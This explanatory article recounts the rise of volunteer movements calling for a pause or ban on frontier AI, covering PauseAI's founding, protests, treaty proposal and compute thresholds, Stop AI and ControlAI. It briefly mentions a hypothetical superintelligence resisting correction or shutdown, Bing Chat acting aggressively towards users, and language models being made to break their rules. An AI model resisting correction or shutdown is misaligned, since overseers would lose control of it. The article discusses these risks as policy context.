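# Grassroots movements for an AI pause since ChatGPT

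## Why did AI safety advocates rarely address the public before 2023?

Grassroots movements for an AI pause are volunteer groups that publicly demand a halt to the development of the most capable AI systems. The best known are PauseAI, an international organisation that began in Utrecht in May 2023; PauseAI US, a separate American organisation; and Stop AI, an American group that uses civil disobedience to seek a ban on artificial general intelligence. A pause would stop companies from training systems above a stated level of capability until somebody can show that such systems are safe. Existing systems would stay in use. A small circle of researchers and writers had worked on the argument behind the demand for about two decades before these groups formed, but seldom took it to the general public.

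AI safety advocates were concerned about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Engineers build a modern AI system by having a computer adjust an enormous number of numerical connections until the system performs well. They only partly understand the result, so they cannot be sure what goals it has picked up. A superintelligence is an AI that surpasses humans at nearly every mental task. If a company built one this way and its goals conflicted with human ones, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Researchers disagree widely about how likely the bad outcome is, but people inside the field have worried about it too. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) cited a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance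 that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 per cent.

Few people worked on AI safety before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley was the oldest centre. From the early 2010s, others joined companies such as DeepMind, which, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, offered them more resources, research time and prestige than universities could. Much of the money and staff came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to do the most good, and through the overlapping "rationalist" community around the web forum LessWrong.

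AI safety advocates were close to the companies they worried about. In his August 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Scott Alexander compared this to a world where Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to one community and went to the same parties. Two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Former OpenAI safety researchers had founded Anthropic, and Alexander wrote that most of its $580 million funding round came from rationalists and effective altruists.

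Before 2023, AI safety advocates mostly addressed researchers, funders and officials. Some did explain the risk to the public. Rob Miles had made YouTube videos about alignment since 2017, and the journalist Kelsey Piper had written about it for Vox since 2018. The Existential Risk Observatory, whose founder describes its work in the forum discussion *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy*, has tried to inform the public since 2021. But almost no one asked people to march or write to a legislator.

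### The reasons for keeping quiet

Advocates feared looking foolish partly because it could damage the field's standing. One researcher recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that when he started his PhD, AI safety was still trying to establish itself as a legitimate research area within machine learning. A public campaign against AI research would have put that effort at risk. Grace quoted the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected that a push for regulation would fail and would leave AI researchers thinking of safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". She also noticed that people quickly dropped the idea of slowing AI down because it made them think of sabotage or terrorism.

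Worry about partisanship, which Grace does not list among the objections she had heard, was part of a wider distrust of mass debate. If one party adopted AI risk as its cause, the other might reject the evidence because of who presented it. Some researchers expected the discussion to get worse even without partisanship. In a LessWrong thread, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), one recalled thinking for years that alignment would go mainstream and that the quality of discussion would then fall. He saw no good way to prevent it.

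Another worry was that warnings would draw people into the race to build powerful AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders, gave the example of an advocate who tells a friend that AI could be enormously powerful and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. The friend takes in only the first point, which is easier to grasp, and tries to make sure that the right country or company gets there before its rivals. Karnofsky (2023), in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, said he had seen this happen in several significant cases, though he felt unable to name them, and he thought governments were especially prone to it. He still wanted people to communicate the danger, but in enough detail that a listener could defend the position in an argument, which most slogans are too short to provide.

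There is public evidence for the mechanism, but it also raises doubts about the norm of keeping quiet. Alexander recounted that people worried about AI safety had helped to start the leading AI companies, partly for safety reasons. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. OpenAI's founders announced their company as a safeguard against dangerous AI, and probably started a race with DeepMind by doing so. None of these people needed a mass campaign to draw them in, because they were the kind of well-placed insiders the field preferred to talk to.

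Most obviously, advocates risked losing access to the laboratories. Alexander described an alliance in which companies funded safety teams, let them work on the newest models and listened to proposals for common safety policies. A campaign of public shaming might end that alliance and alienate the students and academics from whom the field would have to recruit. He also feared that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would slow down because they cared what safety advocates thought, and that less careful rivals would take the lead. He asked whether the reader would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048, dates he said he had made up. He conceded that if the gap were thirty years instead of four, alignment research might advance enough to change the answer.

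These calculations rested on a low opinion of what the public could do. A volunteer organiser in the LessWrong thread wrote that the field's thinkers had "very little faith in the wider info-sphere" and had sometimes discouraged others from broad outreach. *The Social Alignment Problem*, another forum post, complained that people had assumed outreach was hopeless before anyone had seriously tried it. Advocates also stayed quiet because the field was tiny, most of its members were computer scientists with no talent for publicity, and voters cared far more about health care and the economy.

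### Grace's objection

Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI, published her essay on 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT appeared. She had been arguing about the subject with colleagues for months, so the essay was not a response to the chatbot. She complained that people who were prepared to spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly benevolent machine dismissed the idea of persuading others not to build a dangerous one as too ambitious, and she wanted both approaches held to the same standard.

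She meant something fairly ordinary by slowing down. It could be a fall in funding, a shift of effort towards safer kinds of research, or a halt to some category of work until researchers were confident of its safety. Societies do this often, she pointed out, even with valuable technologies. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with little else in common have held back from cloning humans without signing a treaty about it. (The vaccine case also shows that restraint can be a mistake. Her claim was only that it is possible.)

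On the race, she replied with a simple game. Two players each choose whether to build powerful AI. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten. In that game it always pays to build, whatever the other side does. Then Grace added a 50 per cent chance that any building at all destroys everything both players have:

| | The other player abstains | The other player builds |
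|---|---|---|
| You abstain | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

The numbers are your expected gains. You should abstain if the other player abstains and build if the other player builds. Both players are better off if neither builds, so communication is valuable. With Grace's payoffs, the game is a pure arms race only if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent, and above 90 per cent it makes no sense to build even against a rival who does. Grace said that the payoffs were invented and that extinction is far worse than losing ten units. If extinction means losing a thousand units for both players, the first threshold falls to about 1 per cent and the second stays the same. Although the game does not prove that restraint is wise, it shows that "they will build it anyway" is an incomplete argument, because the best choice depends on how dangerous the players think the technology is and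 on what they believe about each other.

She was more dismissive of the objection that asking for slower progress would betray friends at the AI companies. She argued that those friends had no right to endanger everyone, and that many of them shared the worry. She also questioned who "we" referred to, since people outside the AI safety community could run a campaign if one run by the community would damage its relations with the companies. The possible actions she listed included going on television, writing opinion pieces and helping people who were already concerned to organise.

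Grace's evidence that the public would listen was weak. She reported that she had never had trouble discussing AI risk with strangers. A make-up artist in a cosmetics shop had ranted to her about advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago had eagerly agreed with her. She suspected that the sceptics who would not change their minds were mostly in intellectual circles close to the field. These are anecdotes from someone with a stake in the answer, and she called herself "pretty non-confident" about the point. Even if she was right, people who agree in conversation may not be willing to act. She thought some effort to slow AI was probably worthwhile and asked her colleagues to think about it, but she did not endorse a particular campaign.

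### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users within two months. Early in 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat behaved aggressively towards some users, and this drew so much press coverage that the forum post *AI scares and changing public beliefs* urged the field to prepare for the next scare. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model.

About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, but the laboratories did not pause.

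On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of experts signed it, including Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

After that, it was hard to argue that advocates would look foolish for mentioning extinction, but they still had reason to fear losing access. The May statement committed the companies to nothing, which is presumably one reason their leaders could sign it. Advocates who demanded that the companies stop training models could not count on being received as well.

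In a LessWrong thread this year about the field's unreadiness, someone who had read the forum for a decade asked why nobody had prepared media training, accessible material or political contacts in advance, but added that hindsight made the omission look more obvious than it had been. Some replies disputed the premise. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote that he had moved much of his time from technical work to outreach during 2022 because he expected a flood of interest, partly after hearing how anxious well-connected people had become at "a rich person's party". Another commenter thought public communication had gone well because newspapers were sympathetic, polls were encouraging, and the British government was spending millions on safety research. That defence is fair if the aim was to make the subject respectable, but the same commenter acknowledged that the result was still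 a failure for anyone who thought only a strict international treaty would be enough.

A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that public outreach might have succeeded too soon. It argued that dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, and that in the meantime the public would see useful products and familiar harms. By 2028 the alarm of 2023 might look silly, just as the real danger was approaching and governments needed to act. The post advised advocates to be open about their uncertainty over dates and to avoid quarrels with researchers who worked on AI's present harms. Some readers replied that AI would keep doing impressive and unsettling things, so few people would dismiss the warnings as false alarms. The post was at most a qualified defence of avoiding publicity, since it allowed that such early outreach might turn out to have been necessary.

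The disagreement lasted. When asked about the movement's mistakes, interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) often said it had been too insular or had put people off with weird or extreme views. People concerned about insularity will want more public campaigning, while those concerned about putting people off may well want less.

MIRI changed course most sharply. In 2022 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that persuading the leading companies to hold back would only delay disaster, because others would soon catch up. By January 2024 MIRI (2024) saw "a glimmer of hope" because ChatGPT and other developments had widened what policymakers were willing to discuss. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named broad public communication and policy change as the institute's new top priority. MIRI had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that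 governments would agree to stop.

Advocates often describe a choice between an inside game and an outside game. The inside game means seeking influence through access to companies and officials. The researcher who expected public discussion to deteriorate chose this approach. He took a job at an industry laboratory largely so that he could advise the people making important decisions, and he thought the plan had gone well, though outsiders would see little evidence of it. The outside game means putting public pressure on companies and officials, which does not require access to them. PauseAI, which volunteers started in the same month as the extinction statement, is an example.

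## Who founded the protest groups, and what did they ask for?

Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, was an outsider to the researchers and funders who had kept the subject quiet. He is a Dutch database engineer who co-founded Argu, an online platform meant to involve people in political decisions, and later ran Ontola, a software firm. He began to worry about AI after reading *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), he then read about AI safety for several years before doing anything public. He had never worked in the field, so he had little of the access that its members were afraid of losing.

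In the spring of 2023 he put his job on hold. *Could AI lead us to extinction?* (Khatsenkova, 2023) quoted him as seeing "a real chance" that somebody would invent a superintelligent machine within a couple of months, which he expected to end humanity as we know it. Nobody did, and the Effective Altruism Forum post on premature outreach had warned about this kind of false alarm.

Meindertsma was most frightened about computer security, and his argument there did not depend on a date. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw in a program that its makers do not yet know about. Skilled people need a long time to find one, and he put the price at about $100,000. If an AI system could find such flaws for a few cents, most people with access to it would use it to repair software, but a few would use it to attack. The attackers would have the advantage, because defenders need weeks on average to patch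 existing systems. This argument does not require believing that machines will develop goals of their own. But it supports restricting one ability, while Meindertsma wanted to stop the training of the largest general systems altogether.

PauseAI held its first protest on Tuesday 23 May 2023, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Seven people came, by Meindertsma's count. He recalled that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was due to speak there, and that he had told a journalist to expect what was probably the first anti-AI protest in the world. The journalist discussed AI safety with the protesters for half an hour, and Politico ran a story about a "rag-tag group". Meindertsma thought that was a fair description. (PauseAI's supporters have since come to resent the label "anti-AI". Some of them complained about it in the comments under Transformer's *A brief guide to the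 groups protesting over AI*, where one wrote that most people in PauseAI considered themselves techno-optimists.)

In its press release for the day, PauseAI (2023) argued that companies would not stop voluntarily, because they would lose ground to their competitors, and that a government acting alone would hesitate for the same reason. It wanted a summit so that governments could agree on a pause together and make companies stop. The group chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. PauseAI also asked readers whether they would board an aeroplane if half its engineers saw a 10 per cent chance of a crash, and said that half of AI researchers put the chance that superhuman AI ends humanity at 10 per cent or more. That figure probably came from the survey that Grace had cited, in which case PauseAI used the top of the range she gave for the median.

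Three weeks later, when Khatsenkova interviewed Meindertsma, PauseAI had nearly 300 members. It recruited through Discord, an online chat service, so joining probably required little. Meindertsma hoped the European Union would take the lead in calling the summit.

### Students, an Australian campaign and a short-lived non-profit

The day after the Brussels protest, Altman spoke at University College London. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance*, described a line of people waiting to enter a 985-seat auditorium. A handful of protesters stood at the doors and demanded that OpenAI and similar companies stop developing advanced AI before it could harm humanity. One was Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student who worked on existential risk and on solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). He told The Verge that Altman might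 be "selling a grift" and that he very much hoped so, because then there would be no superintelligence to fear.

Students also protested when Altman addressed a business society in Oxford that month. He talked to them afterwards and debated AI safety with one of them, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman debated the safety of AI with an Oxford University student* (2023). Neither protest appears to have led to a separate organisation. PauseAI held many of its early protests in Britain, and its British chapter, PauseAI UK, is now the main protest group there.

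In Australia, Nik Samoylov founded the Campaign for AI Safety, which sought a moratorium on making AI more capable. He put more effort into advertising than into protest. In a newsletter that a supporter reposted as *An update on the Campaign for AI Safety dot org*, he reported that he was using surveys to test billboards and arguments for a moratorium, and planned to turn the results into a handbook. He had also bought time for a trial advertisement on two radio stations in Cairns, Queensland, and learnt that it needed to mention AI several times because some listeners tune in halfway through. The campaign's account held $2,073.24, less than it spent in a week. More than 160 people had joined an online workspace, AGI Moratorium HQ.

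The supporter who reposted the newsletter added that the debate about whether to do mass outreach was over, because outreach was already happening. Another forum member called this hostile and said careless campaigning could seriously harm later efforts, but liked Samoylov's survey work. The supporter answered that there were perhaps only a few months left to get a pause in place if people wanted a 90 per cent chance of survival. Like Meindertsma, the supporter was in a hurry because of a forecast measured in months, and anyone who doubted it had much less reason to hurry.

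Samoylov's group and PauseAI worked together. In *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety*, Samoylov (2023) urged readers to join PauseAI outside Altman's talk at the Melbourne convention centre, and to sign his electronic petition to the Australian parliament before 12 July. He wrote in a later newsletter that the petition, which had 53 signatures, was gaining momentum. The campaign also responded to official consultations, first by the British government in June and soon afterwards by a parliamentary committee in South Australia. In about September, Campaign for AI Safety (2023) was preparing submissions to the United Nations and to the state parliament of New South Wales. It is unclear how long the campaign lasted after that.

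Peter Park, a postdoctoral researcher who worked with the physicist Max Tegmark at MIT, founded the American non-profit StakeOut.AI with Harry Luk and a third person. Park wanted companies to slow the AI race, but the group appealed to the public by focusing on harms that people could already see. It drew attention to women and girls whose likenesses had been used in fake pornography, artists who had lost work to systems trained on their own pictures, and parents who worried about their children's jobs. It held a webinar for Hollywood actors and graded proposals for governing AI on a scorecard that Tegmark presented at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It dissolved in late February 2024 because no grant-maker would fund it, according to Into AI Safety's *StakeOut.AI w/ Dr. Peter Park (3)*.

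PauseAI may have outlived StakeOut.AI partly because it needed so little money at the start. Volunteers with placards do not need a grant.

### From Bletchley Park to thirteen countries

PauseAI protested outside the British summit at Bletchley Park, where governments signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could do catastrophic harm. PauseAI had called for this kind of meeting in May, though it may not have influenced the decision to hold one, and the governments did not agree to a pause. Meindertsma considered the declaration a small first step and wanted binding treaties. He cited two precedents, the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the ban on blinding laser weapons. A pause would presumably be harder to agree on, because those treaties asked governments to give up a particular product or weapon, while a pause would ask them to give up a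 general technology that many of them regard as a source of wealth and military power.

Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that the largest protest up to then had drawn perhaps 20 people, even though supporters had gathered in Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Britain and the United States. Many supporters were software or AI engineers, and he wanted a broader mix. Passers-by were usually friendly. Journalists had covered the first protests because they were new, but largely ignored later ones.

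The American side of the movement grew up around Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US and was previously an activist for animal welfare, a cause in which street protest is routine. She also came from the established AI safety and effective altruism communities, as did Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher at Oxford who leads PauseAI UK. Transformer described Elmore as increasingly critical of those communities. An outsider started PauseAI, but insiders who had decided to address the public came to run its two most prominent national groups. PauseAI's *About Us* lists Elmore among the heads of national chapters, but in a 2026 forum post PauseAI described PauseAI US as a distinct entity.

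Meindertsma, who used to run the international organisation day to day, now chairs its board. Maxime Fournes is the chief executive, and Otto Barten, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, is a board member.

On 13 May 2024, shortly before governments met for a second AI summit in Seoul, PauseAI held protests in thirteen countries, including Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. Meindertsma said the people going to Seoul had to understand that only they had the power to stop the race. In San Francisco, some protesters instead addressed the staff of OpenAI, which presented its new model GPT-4o that day. On one sign, they told the staff to quit their jobs and trust their consciences. About 20 people came to the London protest, roughly the number Meindertsma had given for his largest protest a few months earlier, so PauseAI had spread to many more places without yet drawing bigger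 crowds.

### The founding of Stop AI

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were involved in PauseAI before they founded Stop AI in 2024, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Transformer reports that Stop AI grew out of "No AGI", a loose campaign that began as a social media hashtag. In February 2024, supporters of PauseAI and No AGI protested together at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, according to The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*.

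Kirchner and Reichstadter fell out with PauseAI over breaking the law. PauseAI says that its leaders would not let them take illegal direct action, so the two men started their own group, Stop AI. Elmore told Fortune that she had kicked them out. PauseAI US says that it has never worked with Stop AI. These accounts all come from the PauseAI side, which has had good reason to stress its distance from Stop AI. But they fit with what happened next, because Stop AI's founders made civil disobedience (openly and nonviolently breaking the law in protest) their main method.

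### What would PauseAI's proposal require?

In Brussels, PauseAI asked governments for a summit and for a pause that would last until society was "sufficiently prepared". The group later published a detailed proposal on its website, which it has revised several times. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) called for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Unlike the Future of Life Institute in its open letter, PauseAI set no end date.

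Besides existing systems, the pause would spare narrow ones, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images. For general systems PauseAI drew the line with three tests, and a system that met any one of them would count as more powerful than GPT-4:

- It has more than a trillion (10¹²) parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
- Its training uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.
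- Its expected abilities exceed those of GPT-4.

An inspector can check the number of parameters and the amount of computing, but both are rough guides to what a system can do, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from smaller models and shorter training. The test of ability addresses this problem, but it would require someone to predict how good a system will be before it is trained. A company that wanted to go ahead would have a strong incentive to give a low estimate.

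PauseAI wanted all United Nations members to sign a treaty creating an international AI safety agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would approve new training runs and the release of finished systems, and hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research. As an example, PauseAI suggested requiring approval to train models with more than a billion parameters, a thousandth of the size at which the pause would apply. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, already had 1.5 billion. At that threshold, many university groups and small firms would need the agency's approval to train a language model, although PauseAI's slogans are about the most powerful systems.

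To detect violations, governments would track the specialised chips that companies use to train large models. They could also monitor electricity use, inspect data centres and chip factories, trace money and reward whistleblowers. PauseAI thought this was feasible because so few firms are involved in making advanced chips. It also thought individual countries, especially the United States, could start a pause immediately, and that even California could do so alone. But it did not expect any country to keep pausing for long while its rivals continued development, so it saw a national pause as a first step towards a treaty.

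Companies could resume training above the line only if they could guarantee that the new system would be safe. PauseAI accepted that the alignment problem might be unsolvable, in which case it wanted such training permanently banned. Even a safe superintelligence would have to be under strong democratic control, because PauseAI considered it too powerful for one company or country. Before a system was released, independent testers would have to find that it had no dangerous capabilities, partly by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system do harm. PauseAI added that tests alone were not enough, since testers may miss a capability.

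PauseAI also wanted to slow companies down by banning training on copyrighted material and by making developers liable for crimes that people commit with their systems. People who are not worried about extinction might support either measure.

The most far-reaching clauses of PauseAI's proposal concern long-term policy. A limit on computing works only while dangerous systems need a lot of it. Because chips and training methods keep improving, PauseAI expected that a potentially superintelligent model might one day cost a few thousand dollars to train, perhaps on a home computer. Inspectors could not monitor every home computer, so PauseAI suggested that governments consider limiting the publication of more efficient training methods and slowing the improvement of computer hardware. It compared the limits on publication to government bans on illegal pornography. These measures follow from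 the rest of the proposal, and PauseAI deserves credit for spelling them out. But a pause that affects a handful of companies today could become a lasting control on computer science and the chip industry, which supporters of the pause may not want.

### Who decides that a system is safe?

On Clearer Thinking, the host Spencer Greenberg pressed Meindertsma on the condition for ending the pause. He answered that a system should be "provably safe", with a mathematical guarantee that it would not escape human control or help somebody build a biological weapon. Greenberg returned to the example of software flaws. A system that can find flaws in its owner's program can find them in anyone's, and it cannot tell who wrote the code. So a proof of safety seems to require that the system cannot look for flaws at all, although doing so could be useful.

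Meindertsma conceded that he did not know how to build a provably safe system, how to define one exactly, or whether anyone could build one. He was surer that present systems were unsafe, because people had found ways to make almost every language model break its rules. Greenberg replied that a torch is not provably safe either, since you can kill someone with it, so the standard had to consider how bad the harm could be. Meindertsma said he would leave setting the standard to mathematicians and safety researchers.

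Greenberg then said that a company founder might complain that nobody could tell him what he had to do to be allowed to resume. Meindertsma admitted that the proposal was vague, but argued that politicians can end a pause whenever they choose, while the creation of a superhuman intelligence cannot be reversed.

This is a good reason to pause before every detail is settled. It is less helpful for deciding when to end the pause, because it will apply equally next year and the year after. Delay could also do harm, if the systems that companies don't build would have cured diseases. If nobody can prove a system safe, PauseAI's own condition turns the pause into a permanent ban. Meindertsma's looser suggestion, that experts should agree on a standard and governments should decide who controls the technology, would make it realistic to end the pause. But it would replace the guarantee of safety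 with a judgement about acceptable risk, which people already disagree about.

### What changed after companies passed GPT-4?

By early 2025, several companies had released systems stronger than GPT-4. In the version of 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) no longer mentioned GPT-4 in its main demand and asked for a "temporary pause" on training the most powerful general AI systems. The specific limits it proposed had changed much less than the wording of that demand.

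| | October 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training to pause | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The most powerful general AI systems |
| Size limit | 10¹² parameters | 10¹² parameters |
| Computing limit | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Ability limit | Expected to exceed GPT-4 | Expected to exceed 86% on MMLU |
| Route to a treaty | A summit; all UN members sign | A new, fast process that no single country can veto |

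MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects, from law to physics. GPT-4 scored about 86 per cent on it, so PauseAI removed the reference to GPT-4 but kept the same level. An exam score is easier to check than a general comparison with GPT-4, but it is also narrower, since a system could do badly on law questions and still be very good at breaking into computers.

Keeping the line in place also changed what the pause would do. In 2023 it would have stopped companies from going further than they had already gone. By 2025 it would have stopped them from training a new system as good as the ones they were already selling, unless they could guarantee its safety, though customers could have gone on using the old systems. This is defensible, because a danger does not disappear when companies get used to it, and moving the line up with each new release would have rewarded them for ignoring it.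 Still, the request is more demanding than the phrase "most powerful" suggests, and it becomes more demanding with every release.

The section on the treaty changed because the summits had disappointed PauseAI. Governments had held three without agreeing on anything binding, and ordinary treaties take years. PauseAI now wanted a faster process that no single country could veto. It also wanted the support of all countries, and called the involvement of the United States and China crucial. These requirements conflict, because if a treaty would achieve little without the United States and China, either can block it by staying out, whatever the voting rules.

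By April 2026 the proposal included a named body, the AI Safety Agency, and a new veto. PauseAI (2026) wrote that a large enough coalition of countries should be able to block the release of a superhuman system even after it had been found safe. The coalition could also object to the instructions that the makers gave the system, or to the values they built into it. Earlier versions had done little more than mention democratic control, whereas the veto would let countries reject a system because they disagreed with its purpose, even if it worked as designed. This would lengthen the pause, since countries disagree about values at least as much as they do about safety. PauseAI also used a more respectable comparison than before to support limits on publication, citing biosecurity, where it said such limits had worked quite well.

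### Stop AI's ban and ControlAI's campaign

In a statement of its demands, Stop AI called on governments to ban the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) permanently, rather than pause it, and to shut down every project working towards AGI, including OpenAI as a company. Its protest page *Next Protest At OpenAI* described AGI as an AI smarter than all human experts across all technical domains. That is close to what other campaigners mean by superintelligence, and much stronger than some definitions of AGI, which require only that a system match people at most work.

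Stop AI's demand is simpler than PauseAI's in one respect, which is that nobody has to define safety, because no proof of safety would lift the ban. But somebody would still have to decide which projects are working towards AGI, and a company could say that it was only building a better assistant. PauseAI's numerical limits are crude, but they do not depend on a company's stated intentions.

The two demands are also closer than the groups' quarrel might suggest. If alignment is unsolvable, PauseAI's conditions would have much the same result as Stop AI's ban, at least for systems above the line. If researchers do solve it, PauseAI would allow training to resume under democratic control, but Stop AI would not. Unlike Stop AI, PauseAI would also let OpenAI keep selling its existing products.

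Both groups say the American public agrees with them. PauseAI cites polls in which 64 to 69 per cent supported a pause. Stop AI claims to exercise "the will of the people" because 63 per cent of respondents told the AI Policy Institute in 2023 that regulators should aim to prevent superintelligence. Even if that figure is accurate, someone can want regulators to prevent superintelligence without wanting them to close OpenAI.

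Like these groups, ControlAI dates from 2023 and campaigns against superintelligence, but it has professional staff and holds no demonstrations. It began as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI start-up run by Connor Leahy, who had co-founded the research group EleutherAI. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* names Andrea Miotti as ControlAI's founder and chief executive. While PauseAI's volunteers protested outside the Bletchley Park summit, ControlAI hired a blimp to fly over it. It has since concentrated on persuading British parliamentarians, and Transformer classed its strategy as closer to an inside game.

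ControlAI wants countries to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating superintelligent AI, an aim no milder than PauseAI's. Its backers include Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former British defence secretary, who can more easily endorse that aim than join people who block an office door. A group with more moderate methods therefore doesn't necessarily make more moderate demands.

In 2025, David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, launched Evitable to inform the public about large-scale risks from AI and organise people against them. The same year, John Sherman, who hosts the *For Humanity* podcast, started an organisation to explain the risk of extinction to a general audience.

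## How do the law-abiding groups try to move politicians and companies?

PauseAI thinks a politician can accept the case for a pause and still do nothing about it. In a 2026 post, it asked readers to imagine a policy expert from ControlAI giving a member of the European Parliament a clear, well-prepared briefing. By the end, the member more or less believes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. But to act on that belief, she would have to confront an industry that her government is courting for investment, and take a position before colleagues who are waiting to see who ends up looking foolish. None of her voters has written to her about AI, so she goes back to the subjects they do write about.

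PauseAI's remedy is to organise voters around the issue, so that politicians can see how many care about it and expect them to remember it at the next election. If the same member had been hearing from such voters for six months, the expert's argument would be no stronger, but acting on it would be less politically risky for her. Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares her to a fund manager. A manager who invests like everybody else keeps his clients when the market falls, but one who loses money alone loses his clients too. Fournes thinks many people who worry about AI keep quiet for the same reason, and that a visible movement would show them they aren't alone.

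In February 2026, PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament with Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member. Stuart Russell gave the keynote, the panellists came from four political families, and eight members attended. PauseAI wrote in a post that the Belgian member Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but asked for more public support. Elsewhere in the post, it made the stronger claim that a member could not act without public support. A politician who asks campaigners for more public support may mean it or may be declining politely, so the request is weak evidence that she would act if more people wrote to her.

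Brando Benifei, another member at the conference, went further without waiting for public support. He had helped to steer the European Union's AI Act through parliament, and he suggested extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI towards conditional restrictions on development above certain levels of capability. It was only a suggestion, but it shows that politicians sometimes respond to good arguments without public pressure.

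A constituency in one country would not be enough for the treaty PauseAI wants. The post lists five conditions for a pause: a visible public mandate, agreement among experts and other elites, political will in several major powers, a technical framework ready to use, and the ability to turn a sudden event into political action. PauseAI mostly leaves work on elite agreement and the technical framework to other organisations.

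PauseAI borrows its idea of the sudden event from Mark and Paul Engler, who write about nonviolent protest. They describe a "moment of the whirlwind", when far more people than a movement's regular supporters join in and something politically impossible briefly becomes achievable. PauseAI argues that a movement can use such a moment only if it already has trained volunteers and contacts. It has built a rapid-response system and, by the time of the post, had used it once, when Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos. The result was far short of changing a law, but volunteers reported that the message they received helped them understand the news and explain it to others.

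PauseAI acknowledges that governments restrained human cloning, one of Grace's examples, without a strong constituency demanding it. But it argues that companies and governments have much more to gain from AI than from cloning, so somebody has to push back harder. That is plausible, but it also means pressure from voters would have to outweigh those gains in several powerful countries at once. PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia when it wrote this.

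### Organisers and rebels

Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist, argued that movements make an impression on political leaders by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Respectable-looking marchers show worthiness, a shared slogan shows unity, a long petition shows numbers, and people who stand in the rain show commitment.

PauseAI uses Tilly's list to defend sending politicians many clumsy letters from amateurs, even if the letters persuade no one. Policy experts supply the argument, it says, while the letters show that many voters care, want the same thing, and took the trouble to write. Experienced volunteers who meet politicians in person can supply the worthiness on the list.

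PauseAI takes its idea of its own job from Bill Moyer, an American activist who held that a lasting movement needs people in four roles:

- Citizens understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal.
- Reformers work inside institutions, where they brief politicians and draft policy.
- Rebels force the issue onto the public agenda through defiance.
- Change agents organise the citizens and win over the majority.

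PauseAI classes ControlAI and MIRI as reformers and itself as a change agent. It expects most readers to take it for a rebel group because it holds protests, but says it uses them to show how large and serious its constituency is. It also avoids the rebel label because ordinary people might be afraid to join a group that looked rebellious, and it believes parts of the industry are trying to portray local opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants. PauseAI refuses to ally with anyone it expects to encourage violence.

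This leaves PauseAI in a slightly awkward position, because it has reason to want rebels to exist, provided that nobody confuses them with PauseAI. Moyer thought movements tend to stall when one of the roles is missing, and PauseAI's post accepts that radical activists help by widening the range of acceptable opinion. The post calls Moyer's scheme a practitioner's rule of thumb, not a law. The scheme is useful for dividing up work, but it cannot establish that AI safety is short of organisers in particular.

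### From leaflets to pledges

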